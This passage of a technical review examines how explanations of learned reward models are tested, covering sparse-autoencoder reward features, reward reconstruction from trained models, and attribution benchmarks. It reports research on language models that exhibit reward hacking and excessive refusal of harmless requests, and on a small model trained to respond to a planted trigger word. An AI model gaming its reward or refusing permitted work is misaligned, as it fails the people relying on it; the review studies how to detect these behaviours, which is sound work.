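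Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build such a dictionary into the reward model. They attach the autoencoder halfway up a language model, discard the layers above it, and compute the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. Changing one weight changes the reward only for texts that activate that feature. As with a reward tree, the explanation describes the function that the agent trains on, and the product wᵢzᵢ gives each feature's exact contribution. But the 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, and up to 192 are active for one text, so a complete explanation can have 192 terms.

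The features' names are less exact than the sum. GPT-4o described one feature as covering scientific calculations, programming and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which is too broad to predict much from. Zhang and colleagues also keep the autoencoder fixed while they train the layers below it. A feature that was readable in the original language model may therefore respond to something else after training, although they don't choose the names until then.

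In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) leave the reward model unchanged and train an autoencoder on its internal activity. They look for features that are more active in either the chosen or the rejected responses of a safety dataset, and have GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

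Shi and colleagues then used 32 safety features to select training pairs. After they reversed the labels of a small share of these pairs and trained new reward models, performance on safety fell substantially while performance on ordinary chat hardly changed. The features therefore identify data that matters for safety, but the experiment does not show whether the original reward model relies on them. The selection measures how active a feature is, not how much it changes the score, so it could pick a feature that adds nothing to the score, just as a state can have a large weight and no reward.

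Selecting features by contrast can also pick up the wrong difference. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activity during high-reward and low-reward stretches of reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, scoring 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect separation, but most of them reflected the form of a completed solution instead of the quality of the reasoning. An autoencoder trained without the rewards scored 0.01, so the separation came from how they had selected the data. They studied the agent, not a reward model, but any method that contrasts good and bad responses needs the same control.

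An explanation in plain words has an advantage over highlighted pixels because someone can test it by rewriting a response. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose behaviours that explain why one response scored higher than another. It then tests each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. Behaviours proposed by GPT-4o passed both tests in only 35% to 38% of cases across three reward models. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the outcomes of such tests passed in 38% to 48%. GPT-4o named the features above in a different task, but those names need a similar test before anyone relies on them.

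### Rebuilding the reward from a trained model

An auditor may have the finished language model but not the reward model that shaped it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward from the difference between the language model before and after training. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, and succeeds completely, then

R(x, y) = β log [P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)] + c(x),

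where x is the prompt, y the response, β the strength of the penalty, and c(x) a constant for each prompt. With β at 1, a response that has become three times as likely gets a reward 1.1 higher than one whose probability has not changed.

The method needs only samples from the two models. For each prompt, a new network receives one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. A sparse autoencoder then splits this score into features. Beigi and colleagues look for the features behind *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. They collect examples of it and flag each feature that raises the reward on these examples and contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual.

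They first tested the reconstruction on language models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and the known reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. In their introduction they claim at least 0.89 in every case, but only the best result reaches that. When they trained new language models on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the original models' in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

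Three test cases covered reward hacking: a synthetic one in which training over-optimises an imperfect reward, a bias towards long answers, and excessive refusal. The flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with scores of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the hacked reward itself as the detector scored at most 0.72, and simple rules such as measuring length scored at most 0.79. Penalising the flagged features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This intervention is better evidence than the detection scores that the features capture something the language model had learned to exploit.

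Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can lead to the same policy. They argue that they do not need the original reward, only one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour. The formula partly supports this argument, since it leaves only a constant per prompt undetermined. But it assumes that training reached its optimum, and the samples provide little information about responses that neither model tends to write. If the original reward model gives high scores to responses that the language model never produced in training, the reconstruction will probably miss this.

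The features are less certain than the scores. They describe the reconstructed network, and its correlation of 0.89 with the known reward does not establish that the two rely on the same properties of the text. They could rely on different properties that tend to occur together. Beigi and colleagues could have compared features directly using the five known reward models, but they compare only scores and behaviour. Their method also requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already have recognised the problem that the features are meant to explain.

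## What would count as a correct explanation of a reward?

A direct test of an explanation compares it with an answer the tester already knows, called the *ground truth*. Better training results, or a highlighted frame that looks important, are only indirect evidence that the explanation is right. For a learned reward, "ground truth" can mean three different things, and an explanation that is right under one meaning can be wrong under another.

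### Three meanings of ground truth

Take Michaud and colleagues' reward model for Seaquest, which had learned to read the score display.

| Question | Answer in Seaquest |
|---|---|
| Which states does the true reward pay for? | those in which the player scores, for example by hitting an enemy |
| What does the learned model rely on? | a change in the digits of the score display |
| Which states must a long run pass through? | those in which the submarine surfaces for air, among others |

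If a learned reward model relies on the score shown on the screen, a saliency map that highlights the score describes the model correctly. But the game's true reward comes from hitting enemies, so a tester who judged the map against the true reward would mark it down. The tester would prefer a map that highlights the enemy, even though that map would hide the model's fault.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from medicine. If every X-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, a classifier will learn to detect the cross. A user who sees a map highlighting the cross will call the map bad, although it shows exactly which pixels the prediction depends on.

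A state attribution would not reveal this fault, because the model gives high rewards in the right states but for the wrong reason. Detecting the shortcut requires examining which pixels the model relies on.

States that a run must pass through are a separate case. The submarine runs out of air if it never surfaces, but surfacing earns no points unless it carries a full load of rescued divers. A test that deletes states and measures how much worse an agent does may therefore favour an explanation that picks out trips to the surface, even if the reward model assigns them no reward.

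*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's output. Under its definition, an explanation is correct if it reports what influences the output, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. This seems the right choice for learned rewards too, because an auditor can only judge whether the model rewards the right thing if the explanation shows the model's faults.

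### Answers derived from the data

Researchers cannot look up what a trained network relies on, so they test attribution methods on artificial cases in which they can work out the answer. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated data tables with 20 features, only five or six of which affect the label. The formula that produced the labels also gives the true importance of each feature in each row. Katakam trained a network on each table and scored five attribution methods by their *top-k precision*, the share of the k most important features that appear among the method's k highest scores.

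On a linear task, the best method, LIME, scored 0.915. On a nonlinear task, no method scored above 0.515. On a third task, whose features interact, LIME scored 0.367. Picking six of the 20 features at random would score 0.30 on average, though Katakam does not make this comparison.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object to deriving the correct answers from the data, because those answers may not hold for the model trained on that data. Another benchmark, OpenXAI, includes a proof that its answers are right for the most accurate possible model, but training rarely produces that model. Lee and colleagues also point to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which different models fit the same data about equally well.

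In the dashboard light example, if the labels depend only on the brake, the answer derived from the data is "the brake". If a network uses the light instead, a method that correctly reports this scores 0.

As a precaution, Katakam scores only the rows that the network classifies correctly. This removes cases where the network clearly departed from the formula, but a network that relies on the dashboard light would still pass. The networks on the two harder tasks also reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so they must have learned something besides the formula. The five methods placed between 24% and 63% of their attribution on irrelevant features in these tasks. Katakam counts all of this as error, but some of it may accurately reflect what the networks had memorised.

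### Planted features

Designers can make the answer more reliable by removing every other clue. Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appears on the same range of backgrounds, so the background cannot help to classify it. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on pictures with new backgrounds, which is good evidence that they rely on the shape, but doesn't show which part of it they use. A single corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle, and a map that correctly highlighted only this corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

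Domeniconi and colleagues used these pictures to test the measures that researchers use when they have no known answer. One popular measure, Average Drop, keeps the highlighted parts of an image, hides the rest and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map that highlights the whole image gets the best possible score, because nothing is hidden. Of the measures compared, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers.

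Lee and colleagues also put shapes on backgrounds, but in one version some shapes appeared more often with particular backgrounds. They applied three attribution methods to a convolutional network. When the backgrounds were balanced, the methods placed 94% to 96% of the attribution inside the shape. When they were unbalanced, the share fell to between 50% and 53%. Lee and colleagues explain that the network had learned to use the background, so the lower figures may be correct. If the shape were always treated as the correct answer, the methods would score lower for identifying what the network had learned.

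In another test, they trained a small language model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. They also trained a second version that gave that response more reliably but did worse at other tasks.

| Method | Less reliable model | More reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
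| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP, an estimate of Shapley values | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the models. The ranking of the methods also stays the same, but someone who saw only the first column would conclude that none of them works. A planted feature is a fair test only if the model has learned to use it.

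### Models written by hand

The safest way to know what a network computes is to set its weights by hand, and doing so is the main contribution of *XAI-Units*. Lee and colleagues wrote small networks that each compute one formula exactly, such as a weighted sum, a sum in which one feature can cancel another, or a logical AND. If an explanation method gives a wrong answer for one of these networks, the reason can't be that the network learned a different formula.

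One of these tests exposed an error in Captum, a widely used software library. The attribution method DeepLift should give no credit to features that have no effect on the predicted class, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and when they corrected this, the error fell to 0.

Results on hand-written networks do not always carry over to trained ones. When one feature cancels another, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-written network and 0.060 on trained ones. In the hand-written network, the cancellation reduces the gradients inside the network to 0, so both features get an attribution of 0. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so that some gradient remains. They acknowledge that success on hand-written networks does not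 guarantee success in the real world.

Knowing everything about the network is not enough to determine how much credit each input deserves. Lee and colleagues chose to derive their answers by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually 0. The method matters because, for instance, the key and the treasure chest get different scores under leave-one-out than under Shapley values. Benchmark designers must therefore define importance before they can judge which explanations are correct.

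### Measuring what the model relies on

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues neither derive the answer from the data nor write the model by hand. They measure it, using an existing collection of computer-drawn birds made of six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. They remove one part, ask the model again, and record the change:

importance of part j = f(picture) − f(picture without part j),

where f is the model's output. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the model knows how to handle them. The answer describes this particular model, so the model does not have to be accurate.

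They extended the design to time series because, to their knowledge, nobody had built such a framework for that kind of data. They traced the outline of each bird and recorded the distance from its centre to each point, which gives a series of up to 1,251 numbers. Removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. The best method, RISE, which hides random stretches of the series and observes the output, reached 0.522 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1. KernelSHAP, which treated every point as a separate feature, reached 0.007.

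This is the general test closest to state attribution, because trajectories are also series. But its points are ordered by their position around a drawing rather than by time, and no point changes the meaning of a later one. Success on bird outlines therefore would not show that a method can handle a key that matters only because of a chest 30 steps later.

Their results for tables of numbers show how much a method's score can depend on the definition of importance. The simple gradient scored 0.980, while the other five methods scored between 0.560 and 0.784. But the known answer came from lowering one feature by a hundredth of its range and recording the change in the output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. A benchmark that replaced each feature with a typical value might well have ranked a different method first.

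### Altered inputs that the model has seen

The birds with missing parts meet a condition that most tests ignore. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include it in their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given kind of alteration if it satisfies two requirements. Under *agreement*, the scores must predict the effect of the alteration within a stated tolerance ξ:

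|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

Under *validity*, the model's training must have included inputs altered in this way, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Suppose an attribution implies that blanking out step 12 of a run will lower the return by 1.0, and the return actually falls by 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the attribution passes on agreement. But if the reward model was not trained on blank frames, the fall may only reflect the unfamiliar input, so the attribution fails on validity. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which trains its language model on text with hidden words, so hiding words from that model meets the validity condition by design. Most maps made by blurring an ordinary network's input would not meet it.

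The condition affects the two main models with state weights differently. Preference Transformer takes a whole segment as input and is trained on complete ones, so a segment with a missing step is unlike its training data. Leaving out random steps during training would solve this, but the model being explained would then be somewhat different. Zhang and Kashima's model encodes each state separately and adds up the results, so one can drop a state from the sum without giving the network an unusual input.

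Validity is too strict a requirement for some audits, however. Michaud and colleagues tested their grid reward function on grids unlike any in the training data and found that it penalised visible goals. An agent can also reach unfamiliar states, where it receives whatever reward the function returns. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore a good test of what the function would reward in a new situation, though not of how much a step contributed to a past run.

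### Existing benchmarks for reinforcement learning

Most of this work concerns classifiers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) observes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mainly suit feature attribution in static supervised learning. A few projects test explanations in reinforcement learning, but they explain agents rather than reward functions.

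*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides six game environments, seven attribution methods and five measures of quality. It describes "reward-explaining" methods as one branch of the field, but tests only methods that score the features of a single state by their influence on the agent's action. Its example code discards the column of rewards before computing an explanation. The paper calls the tested methods "explainers based on state importance", but they produce input attributions and do not compare one moment of a run with another.

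XRL-Bench also has no known correct explanations to compare against. Two of its five measures mask features with zeros and check whether the agent still chooses the same action, two add a little noise and measure how much the output changes, and the fifth checks stability. In CartPole, the method TabularSHAP ranked first of seven on both masking measures but sixth and fifth on the noise measures, and without a known correct explanation, nobody can tell which rankings are right. The noise measures need only a function that returns a number, so they would also work on a reward model, but their results would be just as hard to verify.

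Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing explanations of rewards in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different reward functions, such as a point for each dot eaten or a penalty for every step the agent stays alive. They showed explanations of the agents to 100 people, who had to identify each agent's goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People identified the goal in 53.0% of cases from a video of similar situations in training, but in only 22.5% from a saliency map. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right.

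In this study, the correct answer is known because the experimenters wrote the reward that trained the agent. The same design would work with four learned reward functions if someone first established what each had learned. It would then test both whether an explanation of a reward is accurate and whether people can use it.

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark that includes faults in the reward. They plan to give a language model a broken agent and an explanation method, then measure how well the agent performs after the language model has repaired it. In one planned case, a large treasure is worth 1.5 instead of 10, so the agent stays near small treasures worth 1. They have no results yet. The rewards are also written in code that the language model can read, so the benchmark would not show whether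 a method can explain a reward encoded in a neural network.

No benchmark described here scores explanations of a learned reward function against known answers.

### What a benchmark for rewards would need

None of these sources specifies what such a benchmark should contain, but their designs suggest most of it. The benchmark's designers would start with a known reward rule. To test saliency maps and other methods that work on any finished model, they could write the reward network by hand. State weights exist only in a model that has learned them, so testing them requires training a model on labels generated from that rule.

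A decoy would also help, such as a light that comes on at every rewarded event in one training set and at random in another. A model trained on the first set may rely on the light, but in the second set the light doesn't help predict reward. A good method should then explain the two models differently, even on the same run.

The rewarded events must happen at known times that are well apart and vary from run to run. If they always came late, a method that favours late steps would do well without detecting them. The test's designers must also decide how close to an event a highlighted step must be to count as a hit, because a model that sees four frames at once can respond to an event several steps after it happened, and Zhang and Kashima's smoothness penalty spreads weight over neighbouring steps.

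The next step is to check that the trained model follows the rule by comparing its rewards for transitions with an event but no light and transitions with a light but no event. This test is easy to run because a reward model can score one transition at a time. It is a better check than accuracy on new preferences, which is not enough, as the faulty reward in Reacher showed. If the model rewards the light, the correct explanation is the light, and the benchmark's answer must change.

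Equivalent rewards complicate the scoring. Suppose a 60-step segment contains three events, and the rule pays 1 for each event and 0 for every other step. If the model has learned this rule shifted down by 1, ranking the steps by the absolute value of its reward puts the events last. Subtracting the segment's average reward before ranking fixes this, because both the rule and the model then give 0.95 at each event and −0.05 at every other step.

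Potential shaping is harder to handle because it can move credit to almost any step of a run, so a scoring rule that accepted every equivalent answer would accept almost anything. One solution is to allow for shaping only when checking the model, using a distance such as EPIC that is unaffected by it. The benchmark would then score the explanation against the rewards the trained model returns. If the model has learned a shaped version of the rule, its largest rewards may lie away from the planted events, and a correct state attribution should still match the model's rewards.

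Finally, the benchmark needs baselines. Rachum and colleagues plan a lower baseline, where the language model gets no explanation method, and an upper baseline, where it gets a description in plain language. They cite an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, in which none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation. For state attribution, useful baselines include random steps, equal weights and weights that increase over time.

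Another baseline is to print the model's own reward at each step. If the return is a sum, this requires no extra computation and gives a perfect score, so no other method can beat it. The benchmark therefore also needs rules that are not sums, such as the key and chest rule.

### A scoring example

Suppose the model has passed the check, its largest rewards fall on the three events, and the events happen at steps 12, 31 and 47 of the 60. A method gives its three highest scores to steps 12, 47 and 50. It has found two of the three events, so its top-3 precision is 2/3. Three steps picked at random would score 3/60, or 0.05, on average, and would include two or more events in only about one of every 200 segments.

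The result depends on the tolerance, meaning how far a step can be from an event and still count as a hit. If a step next to an event also counts, three random steps match about 14% of the events on average instead of 5%. The method's score stays at 0.67 because step 50 is three steps away from the nearest event. The chance level changes with the tolerance, so it must be recalculated for each one.

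Precision also doesn't measure how the scores are distributed. Suppose a method's scores add up to 1, and it gives 0.3 to each of its top three steps and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 57. About 40% of the total then falls on steps where nothing happened. If it gives only 0.1 to each of the top three, this share rises to about 79%, although the precision is still 0.67. Equal weights would put 95% there. Katakam reports this kind of figure alongside precision. On the nonlinear task, two methods had almost the same precision (0.514 and 0.515), but one placed 24% of its attribution on irrelevant features and the other 41%.

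## How have explanations of rewards been tested so far?

Researchers have had no benchmark made for learned rewards, so they have tested explanations against whatever their own experiments provided: the reward used to generate the labels, an agent's performance, or what a person could work out from the explanation. These tests measure different things, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

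### Comparing each step with a known reward

A simple check is to train a model on labels for whole runs, hiding the reward of each step, and then compare the model's step rewards with the hidden ones. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) did this in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, for rewards that depend on earlier steps in the run. In multiple instance learning, one label covers many items, as with the microscope slides. Here the items are the steps of a run, and the label is the run's exact return instead of a preference.

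Four of the five tasks take place in a square with a treasure zone. The agent has 100 steps, and the state consists only of the agent's position.

- In Timer, the zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step after that.
- In Moving, the zone slides left and right.
- In Key, the zone pays only if the agent has already visited a second zone to pick up a key.
- In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to 1, and the treasure pays the current charge.

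The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander in which a spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off and hover.

Early and colleagues compared four models. The first has no memory and scores each step separately, then adds up the scores, as a standard reward model does. The other three use an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a short vector, the hidden state, from one step to the next. The whole-run model predicts the return from the hidden state after the last step. It doesn't compute rewards, so the researchers derived the reward at step t by subtracting the predicted return up to step t − 1 from the predicted return up to step t. The step-by-step model computes a reward from the hidden state at every step and adds these up. The last model does the same but also passes the current state and action straight to the output, so the hidden state only has to carry information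 about the past.

The table gives the mean squared error on new runs. The Lunar Lander figures are on a different scale and are averages of only the best five of ten trained models.

| Model | Error in | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | returns | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Whole run | returns | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
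| Step by step | returns | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Step by step, with current input | returns | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |
| No memory | rewards | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Whole run | rewards | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Step by step | rewards | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Step by step, with current input | rewards | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

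A model can predict returns well and still get the rewards badly wrong. In Timer, the whole-run model had the second-lowest error on returns, but its error on rewards was 101.8. Every true reward in that task is −1, 0 or 1, so predicting 0 at every step would have given an error of at most 1. In Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander, the step-by-step model's error on returns was about half the memoryless model's or less, but its rewards were no more accurate.

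Potential shaping may explain this, although Early and colleagues do not discuss it. These tasks require memory, but memory also gives the model more ways to assign credit to the wrong steps. For example, a model that can tell the time from its memory could add 5 to the reward for the first step of every run and subtract 5 from the second without changing any of the returns. A model without memory has much less freedom to do this, because it has to give the same reward whenever the agent takes the same action in the same place.

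The last model had the most accurate rewards in all five tasks, though its lead in Lunar Lander is much smaller than the uncertainty. For this model, the rewards in the table are the ones an agent would receive, so they describe the model perfectly and any error comes from what it learned. The test therefore measures the accuracy of the reward model, not the quality of a method for explaining it. The two are hard to separate for the whole-run model. A large error could mean that the network learned the task badly, or that subtracting partial returns is a bad way to explain a network trained only on complete runs.

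Average error also predicted agents' behaviour poorly. In Lunar Lander, the two step-by-step models had reward errors of 7.365 and 9.336, with wide uncertainty on the second, but only agents trained with the first model reliably learned to hover. In Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the best model outperformed agents that had the true reward and the true hidden information. Early and colleagues suggest that some errors in a learned reward may help an agent learn.

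They also examined what the memory had stored by limiting the hidden state to two numbers and plotting them. In Timer, the best model's hidden states lay along a curve in order of time, with a gap around step 50, when the treasure's reward changes from negative to positive. In Key, its hidden states formed separate groups for runs with and without the key. For Charger, they wrote four test runs by hand. Three charged for the best length of time, too briefly and too long, with true returns of 44.2, 33.6 and 30.0 respectively. The fourth moved in and out of the charging zone. The hidden state followed the charge in these runs, which is better evidence than a plot of ordinary runs because the researchers controlled what changed.

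This success depended on choices that nobody could make without knowing the true reward. The researchers chose two numbers because they knew that two were enough for these tasks, and they plotted the one model out of ten with the most accurate rewards. Exact returns also carry more information than preferences. To imitate unreliable judges, Early and colleagues swapped the labels of some runs in the four navigation tasks. Except for the rewards in Timer, the best model did as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels only when at least 30% of the best model's labels were wrong. They did not test labels from people.

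### Blame for breaking a rule

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, use an even coarser label, which records only whether a run has broken a safety rule. A violation is permanent, so the probability that the run is still acceptable can only fall. Their model writes this probability as a product with one factor between 0 and 1 for each step:

P(no violation by step t) = f₀ × f₁ × … × fₜ.

The blame for a step is −log f, where f is the step's factor in the probability that the run is acceptable. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the factors multiply to give a probability of 0.49, and the steps' blames are 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02. An agent can train to keep this blame low. The blame is a form of state attribution for a learned penalty instead of a learned reward.

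In the experiments, a hidden true cost of 0 or 1 per step generates the labels, with a limit of 25 for the run. Low and colleagues compare the blame with this cost through two ratios:

ratio 1 = mean blame over steps with a true cost of 0 / mean blame over the whole run

ratio 2 = mean blame in a five-step window / mean blame over the whole run.

They place the window at various distances from the step at which the total cost crosses the limit. If blame were spread evenly over a run, both ratios would be 1. If blame is assigned well, ratio 1 should be well below 1 and ratio 2 well above 1 when the window is close to the crossing. In three simulated tasks, Ant, BallRun and CarRun, ratio 2 was mostly well above 1 for windows close to the crossing. They conclude from the two ratios together that the blame concentrates near the violation and largely avoids harmless steps.

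Blame can score extremely well on both ratios and still be a poor match for the true cost at each step. Suppose a robot speeds from step 101 to step 200, and every step of speeding costs 1. The total passes 25 at step 126. A perfect predictor would keep the probability at 1 until step 125 and drop it to 0 at step 126, so that step would get all the blame. The 25 earlier steps of speeding would get none, although each cost exactly as much. The blame would mark when the run became unacceptable, while the true cost is spread over all the steps that used up the allowance. Low and colleagues accept this difference. They describe the blame as a signal for controlling an agent and do not claim to recover the hidden cost.

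A value above 1 for ratio 2 is also easy to reach, because the training labels already contain much information about timing. Low and colleagues label the run so far every 20 steps in eight of the 12 tasks and every five steps in the other four. A simple rule could find the 20-step interval in which the label changed and attribute the violation equally to every step in it. In a run of 1,000 steps, this would give a ratio of (1/20) / (1/1000) = 50 inside the interval. The model has the harder task of locating violations in runs without labels, but a comparison with this rule would show how precisely it does so. Preferences between segments contain no such timing information, so these results can't be expected to carry over to reward models trained on preferences.

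### Removing states from expert runs

Zhang and Kashima wanted to test whether their state weights identify the states that matter, but nobody had a list of those states for a simulated robot, and making one would take expertise and a lot of labelling. They instead call a state important if expert demonstrations become much less useful without it. They measure this with behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to imitate the expert's action in each state and uses no reward.

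Zhang and Kashima first rank every state-action pair in the expert data by the absolute value of its state weight. They delete the top 10%, train an imitator on the rest and measure its return, then repeat this with 20%, 30% and 40% deleted. The faster the return falls, the better the ranking. For comparison, they also delete pairs at random, and pairs with the largest absolute learned reward.

They use only expert data because ordinary runs contain mistakes, and deleting a mistake could make the imitator better. This leaves four walking robots, since their Atari recordings include no expert demonstrations. After 40% of the data was deleted at random, the imitators in Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper did as well as before, and the one in Ant lost about 10% of its return. Deleting data by state weight lowered the return in all four tasks, and in Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper it fell significantly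 after the first 10% was deleted.

Zhang and Kashima give two incompatible accounts of what happened when they deleted data by reward size. In the text, they report little effect on Halfcheetah and Walker2d, and an effect on Hopper only after 20% of the data was deleted. In the figure caption, they report that this deletion was more effective than random deletion only on Halfcheetah and Walker2d. They argue that states with large rewards mark the completion of a task rather than the decisions that lead up to it, which fits the account in the text. In both accounts, deleting data by state weight did more damage overall, but it is unclear in which environments the two methods differed.

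The test shows that the weights identify steps that imitators need. It doesn't show whether the weights explain the reward function, because the imitator never uses the reward. Suppose each expert run has 1,000 steps and the robot spends the first 50 getting up to speed. If these 50 steps are ranked first, all of them are deleted in the first round, and the imitator never learns how to start. Deleting 40% of the steps at random leaves about 30 of the 50 in every run. As with the trips to the surface in Seaquest, the starting phase counts as important in this test even if its learned reward is 0.

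Random deletion is also too weak a control. Neighbouring steps of a walking robot are nearly alike, so an imitator can learn from one what it would have learned from the next. When 40% of the steps are deleted at random, the chance of losing ten given consecutive steps is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Deletion by state weight tends to remove whole stretches, because the smoothness penalty gives neighbouring steps similar weights. The weight also depends only on the state, so a posture with a large weight is deleted from every run. Part of the damage could come from this pattern of deletion rather than from which states the model selected.

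Two controls would separate these effects. One deletes randomly chosen stretches of the same length, and the other ranks the states with an untrained weighting network. An untrained network also tends to give similar scores to similar states, but it has learned nothing from preferences. If deletions based on its ranking did nearly as much damage as those based on the trained network's, the test would show little about what the trained network had learned.

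Deletion by reward size partly serves as such a control. The learned reward is also a function of the state, so deleting by its size should also remove similar states together. This makes it the most informative comparison in the experiment, and it is the one on which the accounts conflict.

It also shows most clearly that the test does not measure faithfulness. In a model that adds up rewards, a state's reward is its exact share of the predicted return (its Shapley value, if absent states count as zero). If the text is right, the rewards did worse than the weights even though they account exactly for the model's prediction. That result makes sense for a test of which demonstrations an imitator needs, but it would be strange for a test of how well an explanation describes a reward function.

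Zhang and Kashima also do not test saliency maps, or Shapley values under another treatment of missing states. Since the test is about decisions, the importance measure of Amir and Amir, which compares the values of the best and worst action in a state, would be a natural addition to the comparison. The test also can't use BeamRider, because it needs expert data that BeamRider lacks, even though the assumption that only a few states decide a preference fits BeamRider much better than walking.

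A more direct test would delete the highlighted states from the segments, train a new reward model on what remains, and measure how well it still predicts the judge's preferences. This would show whether those states contain the information behind the preferences, but not whether the original reward model relied on them, because a different model might get the same information from other states.

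### Deletion and insertion with the agent acting again

Training a new imitator changes what is being studied. The alternative is to keep the trained policy, hide the inputs that an explanation marks as important, and run the policy again from the start. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) does this for a robot policy that receives two camera views, the position of the robot's body and a written instruction. The paper studies the policy, not a reward, but its test is more carefully designed than those for learned rewards.

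They begin with one successful run for each of 30 simulated tasks and divide each run into three to six phases at the points where the robot's movements change. Each of the four inputs in each phase forms a block, so a run has 12 to 24 blocks. To remove a block, they replace the input during that phase with an average, such as the mean camera image, or with an empty instruction. The robot then acts on the altered input, which can lead it into situations that the original run never reached. They record whether the robot succeeds or fails at the task.

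Kim and Park estimate a Shapley value for each block from 128 random orders. Each order takes one more run than there are blocks, so a task with 20 blocks needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs. Exact values would need about a million.

The deletion test removes the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measures how much the success rate falls. The insertion test keeps only those blocks and measures how much the success rate recovers. The scores below combine the results for one to five blocks, and higher is better in both columns.

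| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all blocks | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the robot's next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The change in the next action measures local sensitivity, much like a saliency map. It did clearly worse than Shapley values on both tests, so the inputs that most affect the next movement are not always the ones that most affect whether the task succeeds. Leave-one-out was about as good as Shapley values at deletion but much worse at insertion, a difference that the deletion test alone would not have shown. This is plausible because leave-one-out measures each block with all the others present, while insertion removes nearly all the others. Insertion scores are low throughout because a robot with so few intact inputs rarely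 succeeds, and Kim and Park use them only to compare rankings. The difference between the two Shapley methods was not statistically clear.

The deletion and insertion tests are not fully independent of the Shapley values, which scored best on them, because both are based on success rates after replacing inputs with averages. When Kim and Park recomputed the values with grey, blurred or noisy inputs instead, the rank correlations between the versions were 0.73 to 0.82, so the order of the blocks depends somewhat on the replacement. A stricter test would compute the ranking with one replacement and evaluate it with another.

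They also checked their calculation in a small artificial game where they could compute every combination. With 128 orders, the average error stayed below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact values stayed above 0.89. This confirms that 128 orders are enough to estimate Shapley values in such a game, but it doesn't test whether Shapley values are the right explanation.

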